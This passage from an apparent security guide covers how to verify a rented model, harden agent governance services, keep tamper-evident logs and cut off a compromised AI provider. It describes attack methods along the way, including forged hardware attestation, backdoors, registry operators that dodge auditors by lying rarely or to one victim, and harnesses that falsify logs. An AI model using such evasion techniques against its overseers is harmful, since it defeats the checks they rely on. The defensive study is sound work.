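Neither TOPLOC nor zkLLM checks whether the provider billed for the correct number of tokens. A third method, CoIn, has the provider build a verifiable record of its hidden reasoning tokens so that an auditor can check the count. In its tests, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of the inflated counts or invented reasoning, but it cannot confirm that the contracted model produced those tokens.

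### Attested hardware

Hardware attestation moves the trust from the provider to a chip. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's own administrators. Large models also need a GPU with the same kind of protection. If a provider served the model this way, the firm could check it in four steps:

1. **Measurement.** The processor computes a digest of the software as it loads. That software, the model server, then computes a digest of the weights and adds it to the record.
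2. **Signature.** The chip signs the digests with a key built into the hardware. The signed report also includes a fresh random number from the firm, so that the provider can't reuse an old report, and a public key whose private half exists only inside the protected environment.
3. **Check.** The firm or its verifier confirms that the signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer, that the manufacturer hasn't revoked that version of the hardware, and that the digests match the expected values.
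4. **Key release.** If everything matches, the firm sends the environment a secret key, encrypted so that only that environment can read it. The firm encrypts its invoices with this key and accepts only answers that the same environment has authenticated.

Without the last step, a provider could attest one machine and answer from another. The protection adds little computing overhead compared with a zero-knowledge proof. Zhou and colleagues cite measurements on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs in which the protection slowed most queries by less than 7%.

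The check in the third step needs an expected digest from a source other than the provider. For open software, the firm can build the program itself and compute the digest. For a similar reason, Apple publishes the software images for its Private Cloud Compute service. For closed weights, the firm has only the digest the provider gives it. A match then doesn't show what the model does, only that "something with this digest" is running (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*).

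Imamura proposes to run the audit inside a protected environment as well. An attested builder certifies that source code with digest h produces a program with measurement m, and an attested auditor certifies that code with the same digest received a certain audit result. The verifier then checks that the running program has measurement m. Since the builder and auditor are open to inspection, the verifier can rely on the result without seeing the code. A language model needs no build step, so the auditor could run a benchmark directly on the weights.

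The working prototype audits only Python code, using a standard security scanner that runs inside Intel's SGX environment. The version for model weights is a sketch. Imamura also warns that a developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the firm should decide in advance which audits it requires.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, apply attestation to the whole agent. Their system, Omega, runs agents and the model in one protected virtual machine connected to a protected GPU. A small monitor has the highest privilege, followed by the software that manages the agents and enforces policy, then the agents and the model. Omega combines the digests of the agent, the model and any model adaptations into one attested identity. Starting a separate protected machine took about 18 seconds, so Omega puts many agents in one machine and remeasures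 only the parts that change. Its designers report that it performs as well as an unprotected deployment.

Omega is designed for a hostile cloud operator. It could help the invented firm if the model ran inside the same protected machine as the agent, but it gives no evidence about a model called through a provider's ordinary API. It also assumes that a component that passes the check will keep behaving as measured.

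In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) have an organisation check which model, tools and instructions another organisation's agent is running before it accepts a request. In their simulation, the approved model was secretly replaced with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The check stopped the swap every time, and nothing had stopped it before the check was added. The substitute did its job normally, so its behaviour gave no warning.

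All of this happened inside one program that had access to the true configuration. In the version that organisations can install, the computer that hosts the agent reports on itself, so a compromised host can report the approved model while running another. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this limit. If the agent calls a rented model, even an uncompromised host may have only the name that the provider returned.

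### Physical access to the chip

Attestation depends on the signing key staying inside the hardware. Imamura describes TEE.fail, an attack that Chuang, Seto and colleagues presented in 2026. With equipment costing less than $1,000, the researchers intercepted data moving between a processor and its memory and recovered attestation keys from current platforms. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for software that never ran in a protected environment, and the firm's signature check would accept it.

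The attack requires physical access to the machine. An intruder who breaks into the provider over the internet lacks that access, so attestation remains useful against the most common kind of provider compromise. It offers less protection against a data-centre employee or a state that can order the provider to open its racks. Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks, and Imamura leaves them out of the security analysis.

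Imamura's remedy is to place the attested machines with a neutral party that has no reason to cheat, such as a cloud company with tightly controlled data centres. For a rented model, the provider should therefore not house the machines that attest to its honesty. A cloud company that also sells the model would not be neutral either.

### A hostile host and an honest provider

Sometimes the compromised party hosts the agent but does not run the model. The host could invent a model's answer, change it, or report a decision the agent never made. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case with verifiable execution traces. A document lists the agent's components and the kind of proof required for each, and every output comes with a trace that a verifier can check against the document.

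For calls to a rented model, the proof is a notarised transcript. A notary takes part in the encrypted connection between the host and the provider, so the host cannot alter the transcript afterwards. The host can show the answer while hiding secrets such as its access key. Notarised calls typically took less than three times as long as ordinary ones. For public data such as market prices, a relay inside a protected environment was faster and often sufficient. The researchers combined both methods in a trading agent that produced proof for each decision.

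The transcript shows that an answer came from the provider's server, but not which model wrote it. Grigor and colleagues assume that the model service and the agent's other outside components behave as specified and do not collude with the host. The notary must also be independent of the host. Even then, the host can present only the answers that favor it and withhold the rest. The method suits a firm that distrusts its hosting platform but still trusts its model provider.

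### Who can use each method

The table shows what the firm could do without the provider's help, and which parties or components each method still relies on.

| Method | Can the firm use it alone? | What a good result supports | What the firm still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk comparison | Yes, with public weights or a trusted endpoint | The tested answers look like the contracted model's | The reference; that the provider treats tests and real requests alike |
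| Replay | Yes, with public weights | The replayed answers are close to the contracted model's | The independent copy, the recorded inputs and the random choice of requests |
| Activation hashes | No | The contracted model processed this text | The verifier's copy of the weights; a further check that the model chose the words |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | The committed weights produced this result | The cryptography, and the link between the commitment and the contracted model |
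| Attested hardware | No, unless it runs the model itself | Software and weights with these digests produced this answer | The chip, its maker, whoever can touch the machine, and the source of the expected digests |
| Notarised transcript | No help from the provider, but the agent's host must take part | The provider's server sent this answer | The notary and the provider |

The table is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that customers cannot adopt any cryptographic or hardware protection without the provider's cooperation. That finding covers ten defences: eight protocols for running a model on encrypted data, NVIDIA's protected GPUs, and zkLLM. Customers can deploy six other defences against the provider without its help. Five of these disguise the data the customer sends, and only the sixth, the test by Gao and colleagues, checks the model.

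A firm renting a closed model therefore has to negotiate for this evidence before it signs the contract. It could ask for attested serving with published server software, a digest of the weights deposited with an outside party, and the right to use its own verifier. If the provider refuses, the firm could use an open-weight model for its payments, run either on its own machines or by a host it can audit by replay. An open model may be somewhat less capable, but reading invoices is a fairly narrow task, so the difference may not matter much.

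### A backdoor in the contracted model

All of these methods compare what ran with what the firm contracted for, so none of them shows that the contracted model is safe. Whether they can detect tampering depends on when it happened. If an intruder changes the weights after an outside party has recorded their digest, attestation should reveal the change, and replay against an older copy may too. Zhou trained backdoors into three small open models, and replay against the originals detected about 99% of the backdoors with ten prompts, because the training had also changed the models' ordinary answers.

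If somebody planted the backdoor before the provider released the model, the reference copy contains it too. Replay would reproduce the false answer, a zero-knowledge proof would confirm the computation, and the attested digest would match. An attested benchmark would help only if it included the trigger. When an invoice contained the supplier name that triggers the backdoor, the firm would receive a false payment proposal with valid proof that the contracted model wrote it. The gate would still have to compare that proposal with the purchase order.

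## Protecting the governance service from its own compromise

Suppose the invented firm lets its suppliers' billing agents send invoices directly to its invoice agent. The firm must then recognise real suppliers' agents, limit how often each agent may call, and shut out any that misbehave. A governance service can do this for many organisations at once. The firm then depends on the governance service rather than the model provider for this job, and whoever controls that service can let impostors in.

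### How SAGA controls contact between agents

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, describe a governance service of this kind, developed at Northeastern University. They call it "the Provider", so when they write that the Provider is trusted, they mean this service and not the model provider. Contact between two agents works like this:

1. Each user opens an account, and an outside identity service confirms that the user is a real person.
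2. The user registers an agent. She creates its keys, signs its address and public keys, and uploads a batch of one-time keys with a contact policy.
3. The contact policy states which agents may call and how many one-time keys each may have. The firm might allow ten keys to any billing agent at a certain supplier's domain.
4. When a supplier's agent asks for contact, the service checks the policy. If the policy allows the contact, the service hands over the invoice agent's signed address and a single one-time key, and reduces the caller's remaining budget by one.
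5. The two agents derive a shared secret from their keys. The invoice agent uses it to encrypt a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, which the caller attaches to every message. They don't need the service again until the token runs out.

If each token allows 20 requests, a supplier's agent with ten keys can send at most 200 before the firm renews the agent's budget. An intruder who takes over that agent faces the same limit. In tests, SAGA blocked seven kinds of attack by hostile agents and limited an eighth, in which the agent held a valid token.

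These results assume an honest governance service. In SAGA's threat model, the service may try to learn who contacts whom, but it follows the protocol and nobody tampers with its registries. Signatures offer some protection even if the service is dishonest. It can't replace the invoice agent's address with its own, for example, because it lacks the user's signing key. But in the 2025 protocol the user's signature doesn't cover the contact policy, so the service can alter the policy unnoticed. Slides for a later conference talk on *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026) list the policy among the items the user signs. Anyone who checked that signature could detect an altered policy, but the service could still ignore the policy and hand out keys.

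The protection also depends on the certificate authority, which vouches that a public key belongs to a particular user. SAGA's design places the authority outside the service, but the test version ran it inside. An intruder in the service could have certified a new key in a user's name and then forged that user's signatures. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, has a similar weakness because it uses one key to sign messages, grants of authority and log checkpoints. Anyone who steals that key can forge all three. A firm assessing a governance service should therefore ask which keys the service holds and who runs the certificate authority.

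### Six classes of attack

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) drops the assumption that the service is honest. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru also helped design SAGA. The paper divides the service into three components: a protocol manager that handles requests, an access control engine that decides whether one agent may contact another, and a database that stores the registries and policies. The researchers carried out 16 attacks in six classes. For each class, the paper lists the components that make the attacks possible if compromised, and compromising any one of them is enough.

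| Class of attack | Component that must fall | An attack the researchers carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking access to the system | Protocol manager or database | Changing a new user's password before storing it, so that she cannot log in |
| Making agents untraceable | Protocol manager | Skipping the check that a user is a real person |
| Stealing private data | Protocol manager or database | Copying a user's e-mail address and password |
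| Blocking the management of agents | Protocol manager or database | Discarding a request to revoke an agent and reporting success |
| Allowing unauthorised contact | Protocol manager, access control engine or database | Giving a hostile agent all of the target's one-time keys instead of one |
| Blocking authorised contact | Protocol manager, access control engine or database | Deleting an agent's one-time keys, so that nobody can reach it |

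The protocol manager and the access control engine are both parts of a program called the controller, so an intruder who takes over that program probably gains the powers of both.

Blocked management is particularly dangerous because requests appear to succeed. If the firm revokes a supplier's agent after a fraud, the service may confirm the request but leave the agent active. Users are more likely to notice blocked access, but because SAGA allows each person only one account, a corrupted registration may keep someone out even after the operator has repaired the service. Attackers can also combine classes of attack. If they skip the identity check and then allow unauthorised contact, they can reach the invoice agent through an agent that nobody can trace to a person.

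The firm can limit unauthorised contact by having the invoice agent keep its own copy of the policy and count the keys each caller uses. This defence is incomplete because, as Laws and colleagues point out, a caller that the agent turns away still has the agent's address and a one-time key, and may try again under another identity.

*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) limits the harm a compromised directory of agents can do. An attacker who manipulates the directory can hide legitimate agents but can't get unauthorised ones accepted, because callers also check signatures from a separate authority. Anyone who steals that authority's signing key can still vouch for any agent under it.

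### Copies that crash and copies that lie

Operators commonly run several copies of a service so that it survives crashes. Raft, a widely used method, needs 2f + 1 copies to survive f crashes, so three copies can survive one. One copy is the leader, the others store the changes it sends, and a change takes effect once a majority has stored it. But Raft assumes the leader is honest, so an attacker who controls the leader can send false changes and the other copies will store them.

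A fault is Byzantine if the faulty component may do anything, including giving different answers to different parties. Byzantine agreement usually needs 3f + 1 copies of the service to tolerate f faulty ones, because the groups of copies behind any two decisions must overlap enough. If f of n copies may fail to answer, the service has to act on n − f answers, and any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f copies.

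- If copies only crash, one copy in common is enough to carry the earlier decision into the later one. This requires n − 2f ≥ 1, so n ≥ 2f + 1.
- If f copies may lie, the overlap must contain at least one honest copy as well. This requires n − 2f ≥ f + 1, so n ≥ 3f + 1.

If the governance service runs as three copies and one is compromised, two groups of two may share only the compromised copy. That copy can report to one group that the firm has revoked a supplier's agent and to the other that the agent is still active. With four copies, any two groups of three share at least two copies, so at least one shared copy is uncompromised.

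SAGA-BFT, the strongest of the four hardened designs that Laws and colleagues propose, applies Byzantine agreement to both the controller and the database. It prevents false decisions as long as the number of compromised copies stays within the tolerated limit. Each copy often has to exchange messages with every other copy, so traffic grows with the square of the number of copies instead of linearly.

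SAGA-BFT doesn't keep data secret, because every copy can read it. If each of four copies independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised and leaks the data is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, compared with 1% for a single copy. The chance that two or more are compromised, which is enough to defeat the agreement, is 0.06%.

That low figure no longer holds if the copies share an administrator. If all four run under one cloud account that an intruder has a 0.5% chance of taking over, the risk rises from 0.06% to about 0.56%. Sharing a codebase also raises the risk, and Knight and Leveson found that even separately written versions can share faults. An operator that claims its service tolerates one copy giving false answers should therefore be able to show that the copies have different administrators and accounts, and ideally different software.

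Byzantine agreement is better suited to the registry than to the agents it governs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the classical methods assume deterministic, verifiable behaviour, which language models lack. A contact policy gives one correct answer to each request, so honest copies of the registry will agree.

### Monitoring the records and probing the service

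SAGA-MON keeps the cheaper crash-tolerant copies and looks for false decisions afterwards. Trusted software in front of the service records every request and reply, and a separate verifier reads the database's contents from disk. For each request that the service reports as successful, the verifier:

1. looks for a database change with the same identifier within a set time;
2. checks that the change matches the request, for example that exactly one one-time key is gone;
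3. checks the decision against its own reconstruction of the database, to see whether the policy allowed the contact;
4. updates the reconstruction.

A request with no matching change suggests that the service discarded it, and a change with no matching request suggests that someone inserted it. The verifier also checks whether refusals were justified. The researchers let it wait up to 100 milliseconds for a match, which was long enough to avoid false alarms when the controller and database were on opposite coasts of the United States.

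The cloud operator runs this monitor, so it offers no protection against the operator. It may also miss a skipped identity check, because neither record necessarily shows whether the service consulted the identity service.

SAGA-AUD needs only an ordinary customer's access. Customers or their agents send the service requests to which they know the correct response:

- They try to register a user with invalid credentials, which the service should refuse.
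- They register an agent, revoke it and then try to reach it.
- They register two agents whose policies forbid contact and try to connect them.
- They register two agents whose policies allow contact and check that they can connect.

An incorrect response shows that something is wrong, but often not whether the controller or the database is at fault. Neither monitoring nor auditing reveals that someone has quietly copied private data.

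### Assigning agents to shards, and what each design costs

SAGA-HYB divides users and agents among shards, separate installations that each hold part of the registry. It puts the agents with the most authority on shards that use Byzantine agreement, moderate-risk agents on monitored and audited shards, and low-risk agents on shards that tolerate only crashes. The firm would put its invoice agent on a Byzantine shard and could put an agent that schedules meetings on a cheaper one. A break-in at one of n shards affects roughly 1/n of the data.

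However, a router directs all requests to the right shard, and Laws and colleagues don't include it among the components an attacker may control. A hostile router could at least block requests to any shard. Weak shards can also endanger agents on strong ones. An intruder could register untraceable users on a weak shard, and those users' agents may still be able to contact the invoice agent if its policy is broad.

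The researchers ran all the designs in containers on one 16-core machine. The crash-tolerant versions used three copies of a database called RethinkDB, and the Byzantine version used four copies of BigchainDB, so each version could tolerate one faulty copy. In the auditing tests, probes made up 25% of all traffic. The table gives throughput for the most common kind of request, and delay for tasks in which the agents were in Europe and Asia and the service was in the United States.

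| Design | What it still assumes | False decisions | Throughput compared with SAGA | Delay from the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | The whole service is honest | Pass unnoticed | 100% | 0.32 s |
| SAGA-BFT | At least three of four copies are honest | Prevented | About 1% | 2.45 s |
| SAGA-MON | The cloud operator, the verifier and most copies are honest | Detected shortly afterwards | About 95% | 0.33 to 0.34 s |
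| SAGA-AUD | The service cannot recognise auditors | Detected if a probe meets one | About 85% | 0.33 to 0.34 s |
| SAGA-HYB, one Byzantine shard in ten | The router is honest; otherwise as for each shard | Depends on the shard | Not reported | 0.63 s on average |

The 1% may partly reflect differences between the two database products rather than the overhead of Byzantine agreement. But the benchmarks replicated only the database, and replicating the controller would add to that overhead. The models spent between 8 and 34 seconds thinking in the three test tasks, so a firm with 1,000 invoices a month would hardly notice another two seconds. The loss of throughput would be a much bigger problem for a service with thousands of customers.

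The hybrid's result, about twice SAGA's latency, comes from a formula that averages over the shards. With nine monitored shards and one Byzantine shard, the average is

(9 × 0.33 + 2.45) / 10 = 0.54 s,

and the router accounts for the remaining 0.09 s. An invoice agent on the Byzantine shard would still wait about 2.5 seconds.

### How many probes are enough

If each independent probe has a 1% chance of exposing misbehaviour, the chance that 300 probes expose it is

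1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.951, or about 95%.

Laws and colleagues use the same reasoning. They write α for the share of requests that the service falsifies and q for the chance that a probe notices when it meets a falsified one. If an auditor sends m probes every δ seconds, then

P(detection within T seconds) = 1 − (1 − αq)^(mT/δ)

and the average time to the first detection is

δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m).

Their example uses four probes every 15 seconds. At that rate, 300 probes take just under 19 minutes, and if αq is 1%, the first detection comes after about six minutes on average.

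The attacker in their experiment was much less careful and falsified 30% of requests, so nine effective probes would have been enough for 95% confidence. Monitoring caught every attack the researchers injected, after a brief delay. The formula predicted that auditing would catch 3.6 attacks in a minute, and it caught about that many. The experiment did not test skipped identity checks.

The paper also calculates that, to have a 90% chance of staying undetected for 60 seconds, an attacker must keep the share of false answers, α, below about 0.66%, or one request in 150. On a service that handles 10,000 requests a minute, this allows about 66 false answers, and an attacker who wants to reach the invoice agent may need only one.

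### Lies told to only one customer

This arithmetic assumes that the service treats auditors like everyone else. Laws and colleagues warn that a service able to recognise auditors could behave correctly for them, so they advise auditors to use ordinary accounts and software and to imitate normal timing. But an attacker targeting a particular victim doesn't need to recognise auditors. If the service lies only about the firm's invoice agent, even 300 probes between an auditor's own agents can't expose the lie. The experiment didn't cover this case, because its hostile controller attacked all users.

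If the service gives false answers only to some customers, detection also depends on who sends the probes. Suppose it consistently gives false answers to one customer in 100, chosen at random. If one customer sends 300 probes, the chance of detection is about 1%, because that is the chance that the customer is a victim. If 300 different customers send one probe each, the chance is about 95%. The firm should also probe its own working agents, for example by trying to reach the invoice agent from an account that its policy forbids. Such a test would miss an exception made only for the attacker's agent, so the invoice agent still needs its own list of permitted callers.

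Customers are more likely to catch the service lying to only some of them if they can compare what it tells each of them. In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), the registry adds evidence of each registration to a transparency log, a record that others can check and that should only grow. A dishonest registry could still keep two versions of the log. A Merkle root, a short digest of the whole log, doesn't prevent this by itself, because the registry could give different readers valid roots for different histories. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which concerns hardware benchmarks, explains that readers can prevent this by requiring an outside witness's signature, unless the witnesses collude. *NostrAgent* (2026) uses no witnesses and accepts that contradictory statements to separate groups of servers can go undetected.

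Contradictory signed statements are strong evidence of misconduct once somebody compares them. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) proves that an agent that has signed two different messages for the same step of the same task is malicious, provided that nobody has forged its signature. The paper's protocol detects such contradictions when both versions reach the auditor, but it doesn't prevent them. The firm could apply this by having the governance service sign every version of its contact policy with a version number. Two different policies with the same number would then prove that the service, or someone with its key, had signed a false one.

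Other parties' records help too. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign a record of what its own agents did. The signature prevents the organisation from changing its account later without contradicting itself, though it doesn't prove that an action happened.

A compromised service can also put any date on a record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) therefore uses the time at which a transparency log received each record, and rejects records that arrived after the key that signed them was revoked. This means trusting the log's clock instead of the service's.

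### When detection comes too late

In one of the test conversations that Laws and colleagues publish, a hostile agent called Mallory asked another user's agent for the user's travel expenses, e-mail address and bank account number, supposedly for a reimbursement. The agent supplied all three in its first reply. If a compromised service had allowed that contact, an alarm a minute later could have stopped further conversations but not recovered the account number.

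Monitoring might be fast enough if an alarm automatically suspended the receiving agent, because the verifier waits only 100 milliseconds and a model usually takes longer to answer. The researchers didn't test this. Later detection is more acceptable for blocked registrations or contact, where the usual harm is delay, though delay can be serious in an urgent task.

### Where the checking can stop

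Each of these remedies adds something else to trust, such as the monitor's verifier, the router or the witnesses. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026) describes the same problem with the root authority of its identity system. An intruder who controls the root can issue false records with valid signatures, and ordinary signature checks can't detect them because they rely on the root. The paper proposes safeguards including audit logs, protected keys and threshold governance, which requires several parties to approve a decision, much like k-of-n payment approval. These reduce the risk, but the firm still has to trust that not too many approvers are dishonest.

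Adding a second verifier is useful only if it can fail independently of the first. It may be better to have the existing parties check one another. If a customer's probe gets a wrong answer and the monitor raises no alarm, the customer has found a problem with both the monitor and the service. The operator can also insert a false database entry to see whether the monitor reports it. This would reveal a broken or neglected monitor, but not a hostile one that recognises the test.

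The firm can reasonably stop adding checks when a false answer from the last unchecked party can't cost more than the firm is willing to lose. A hostile governance service could connect an impostor to the invoice agent, and the impostor might persuade the agent to propose false payments. But the gate has its own supplier list and payment key, so losses would stay within the $50,000 daily limit as long as the governance service controls neither the gate nor the director's approval. In that case, monitoring and the firm's own probes are probably enough. If an agent holds medical records or trade secrets, a payment limit can't cap the loss from even one unauthorised conversation. The firm then has good reason to pay for Byzantine agreement or to block outside agents from contacting that agent.

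## Cutting off a compromised provider, recovering and rehearsing

A firm that suspects its model provider is compromised has to find out what the agent has already done, and it can't rely on the provider's log for that. It needs its own record, which it has to start keeping before anything goes wrong.

### What the firm should log

The invented firm's gate and executor already log each proposed payment, the decision on it, the instruction to the bank and the bank's reply. The firm should also keep the director's signature for any payment that needed one, and the full text and time of each request to the provider and each answer. To record these requests and answers, the firm needs a small logging proxy that carries all traffic between the harness and the provider. If the harness runs on the provider's platform, the firm can't see the requests, so its own record begins with the proposed payment.

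The fields in an audit log matter as much as the events it records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a draft internet standard for agent authorisation lists seven minimum audit fields but omits details such as the recipient. A payment log with only those fields would show that the agent requested a payment, but not who was to receive it.

Hash chaining makes later changes to the log visible. Each record rᵢ gets a digest that also covers the digest before it:

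hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁).

If someone edits the fourth of ten records, the stored digests no longer match from the fourth onwards. But an intruder who controls the log can recompute them all. An intruder can also delete the last three records, because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The firm must therefore keep the latest digest and the number of records somewhere the intruder can't reach. It could send them to a time-stamping service, which signs the digest and the time, or to storage that prevents overwriting and deletion. An append-only log under the firm's own control is weaker evidence for an outsider because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) puts it, such a log "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model".

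If the firm sends out a digest every ten minutes, an intruder can still rewrite up to ten minutes of history. Airlock, by Abdollahi and colleagues, reduces this gap to a few seconds for file accesses and some network traffic. The invented firm could close the gap for payments by having the executor wait for the time-stamp before instructing the bank, since a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter when paying an invoice.

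Invoices may contain personal data that the firm must eventually delete. *aiAuthZ* (2026) computes the chain over digests of the sensitive content, so the firm can erase the content and still verify the chain.

### Comparing the log with other records

A valid hash chain shows that nobody changed the log after writing it, but the original entries may still be false or incomplete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with aider, a programming agent. They gave its harness a hash chain and made the harness write false records in 28 runs, omitting one of the model's replies in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain verified every time, but a separate ledger that logged the traffic between harness and model from outside exposed all 28.

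The comparison has to run in both directions, because entries that appear only in the ledger point to omissions, and entries that appear only in the harness's record point to inventions or changes. In a stricter test, with rules fixed before the records existed, Dai and colleagues found 64 of 66 alterations this way and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. When reading the record alone, the model that best distinguished altered records from clean ones noticed 49% of alterations, and a human panel noticed 37%. The firm should use a program to compare its records instead of asking a person or a model whether the log looks right.

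For payments, the bank's statement is the most useful outside record:

- A payment on the statement with no matching entry in the executor's log suggests that someone has used the payment key without going through the gate.
- An instruction in the log with no matching payment suggests a failure, a delay or a false log entry.
- If both records show a payment but the provider's log doesn't, the provider's log is incomplete.

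The same method works for a mailbox or cloud account, using the mail server's or cloud company's own records, unless that company is also the suspected provider.

Some comparisons will be inconclusive. In a teaching example by Zhao, a firm claims that a person approved every e-mail its agent sent outside with an attachment. One e-mail has a matching approval on a separate server. A second has only a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, and the server's complete log contains no approval, so the claim is false. Zhao calls a third e-mail undecidable because the server's log for that hour is missing. An investigator of the invented firm's payments should likewise treat a payment as undecidable if its record is missing, and list the missing record instead of counting the payment as approved.

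Dai and colleagues were guarding against a dishonest harness, so they could trust the model provider's records to check their ledger. The provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs matched the ledger byte for byte. When the provider itself may be compromised, a mismatch still shows that one of the two records is wrong, but a match proves little, because a hostile provider can accurately store the false answers it sent.

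The firm's logs can't show what happened inside the provider. They won't reveal a hidden system prompt, changed weights, a filter that was off, or an employee who read the invoices. The proxy stores forged and genuine answers in the same way.

### The cut-off procedure

The firm should decide in advance who may start the cut-off and what evidence is enough. One unexplained payment is probably enough, because a false alarm costs a day of manual work. The procedure has five steps:

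1. **Stop the executor.** It holds the payment key, so this ends the agent's payments whatever the model or provider does next. The executor should refuse new instructions but keep running, so that it can finish its log entries.
2. **Revoke credentials at the systems that issued them.** The bank cancels the payment key and the mail server cancels the mailbox token. Clicking "disconnect" in the provider's console is not enough, because the provider may keep a working copy of the token.
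3. **Block connections to and from the provider.** The block should cover intermediaries, update services and any of the provider's software on staff computers.
4. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the logs, the agent's memory and its configuration, then send a digest of the copies to the time-stamping service. They also ask the bank and the mail server to keep their records, which those companies may otherwise delete on a schedule. They disconnect suspect machines but leave them running, because switching them off can destroy evidence in memory.
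5. **Tell the people affected.** The bank comes first, since it may be able to stop a recent payment. Suppliers and anyone whose data the provider held come next. Staff should use contact details from outside the provider's systems, and should not use a mailbox that the provider could read.

Several people can work on these steps at once, but revoking credentials should not wait for the network block, because a provider that holds a mailbox token can use it from its own machines, where the firm's firewall has no effect.

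Cutting a connection can also trigger a task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that launches one when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The paper recommends keeping a list of everything each agent has started, scheduled or delegated, with the permissions each task uses, and disabling any task that would launch this way before stopping the agent. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over first. The invented firm would therefore check this list before the third step.

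Revoking a credential leaves the agent's account in place. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's session from removing its identity and permissions, and warns that an identity left registered is a dormant threat. After the emergency, the firm should delete the old agent's accounts on every system and create new ones.

### Why the provider's stop button may fail

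A stop button in the provider's console sends a request to the provider's servers, so a hostile provider can display "stopped" and keep the agent running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. It also makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. If the agent runs on the provider's platform, that responsibility may fall to the provider the firm is trying to cut off.

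Stop controls can fail even when everyone is honest. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five of them can pause for approval before an action. In all five, if the agent had started two actions at once, one could go ahead while the other waited for approval, so a person who then clicked "reject" was too late to stop the first. Khan also found that some actions took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out.

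In live tests with real models, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked an action in this way. The rate depended considerably on the task, and the fault did not appear on a benchmark of more natural customer-service tasks, where models made their changes one at a time. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that must approve every action. Provided that no action could bypass it, the gate blocked all the failures he had measured, and it added about a millisecond to each change. He did not test hosted commercial platforms, because outsiders have no local software to examine.

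Whoever sends a stop command also has to prove their authority. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that agents may obey a stop command without checking who sent it, so an attacker could halt payments with a forged message. The firm could let any of several named employees stop the executor but require two of them to restart it. Restarting needs the stricter check because a false restart gives the attacker access again, while a false stop causes delay.

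### Work that is half done

Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why a stopped agent may still cause payments. Suppose the agent puts a message in a queue and reserves funds. The firm then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process end. Another program can still pick up the message from the queue and spend the reserved funds.

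The proposed solution has two parts. First, the firm retires the version number attached to the agent's authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Then every system that can produce an effect installs a fence, a rule that refuses requests under the old number. A list must include everything each system accepted before installing its fence. The result is "quiescent" if the list is complete and no work remains open, "not quiescent" if some work is still open, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing, however long the firm has waited.

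Zhu and Wang tested this with small prepared scenarios. In both tests, a scheduled action still went through when they only cancelled it or retired the authority without a fence. With both measures in place, the system refused the late action, even after a restart. The protocol's designers wrote these tests themselves, and no real provider took part. They acknowledge that a system can never count as quiescent if it offers no way to query it, fence it or wait for its permissions to expire. From the firm's side, a hostile provider is such a system, so the firm must place its fences at the bank, the mail server and its own executor.

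For invoices, what to do depends on how far each payment has gone:

| State when the executor stops | What staff do |
|---|---|
| Proposed but not approved | Discard the proposal and start again from the original invoice |
| Approved but not sent | Mark the approval's single-use number as used, so that nobody can use it later |
| Number marked as used, but no reply from the bank | Ask the bank whether it received the instruction, and send nothing until it answers |
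| Accepted by the bank for a later date | Cancel it at the bank if anything about it is doubtful |
| Paid | Compare it with the purchase order and ask for the money back if it was wrong |

Staff should also ask the bank for a list of standing orders and scheduled payments, since the agent may have created some that will run without the executor.

### How the firm keeps working

The firm still has about 48 invoices to pay each working day. The table compares three fallbacks, with rough estimates for this firm.

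| Fallback | Delay before it works | Capability | What it may share with the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pay by hand | A few hours, if they have bank access and know the steps | Complete but slow: at ten minutes each, 48 invoices take eight hours | The sign-in service; invoices stored only on the provider's platform |
| Second provider | Under an hour if the firm has tested it; weeks if it has no contract | Similar, though the agent's instructions may need changes | Cloud company, router, client library, key store, the agent's memory |
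| Self-hosted open-weight model | Minutes if it is already running; days or weeks if the firm has to find hardware | Probably enough to read invoices | The platform that supplied the weights; the agent's memory |

Processing invoices manually is the best first choice here, because it takes about one full-time employee and most invoices can wait a few days. Manual work would be much less suitable for round-the-clock customer service. Staff have to keep practising, because after a year of automatic payments they may all have forgotten how to match an order to an invoice.

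A second provider is quicker to scale up than a self-hosted model, but its protection is easier to overestimate. Many firms switch between providers through a router, and switching doesn't help if the intruder controls the router. A self-hosted model avoids that problem, but the firm has to verify the weights against a digest from their publisher and keep the machine running. The payment limits and approval rules should stay the same whichever model the firm uses, even if an emergency makes it tempting to relax them.

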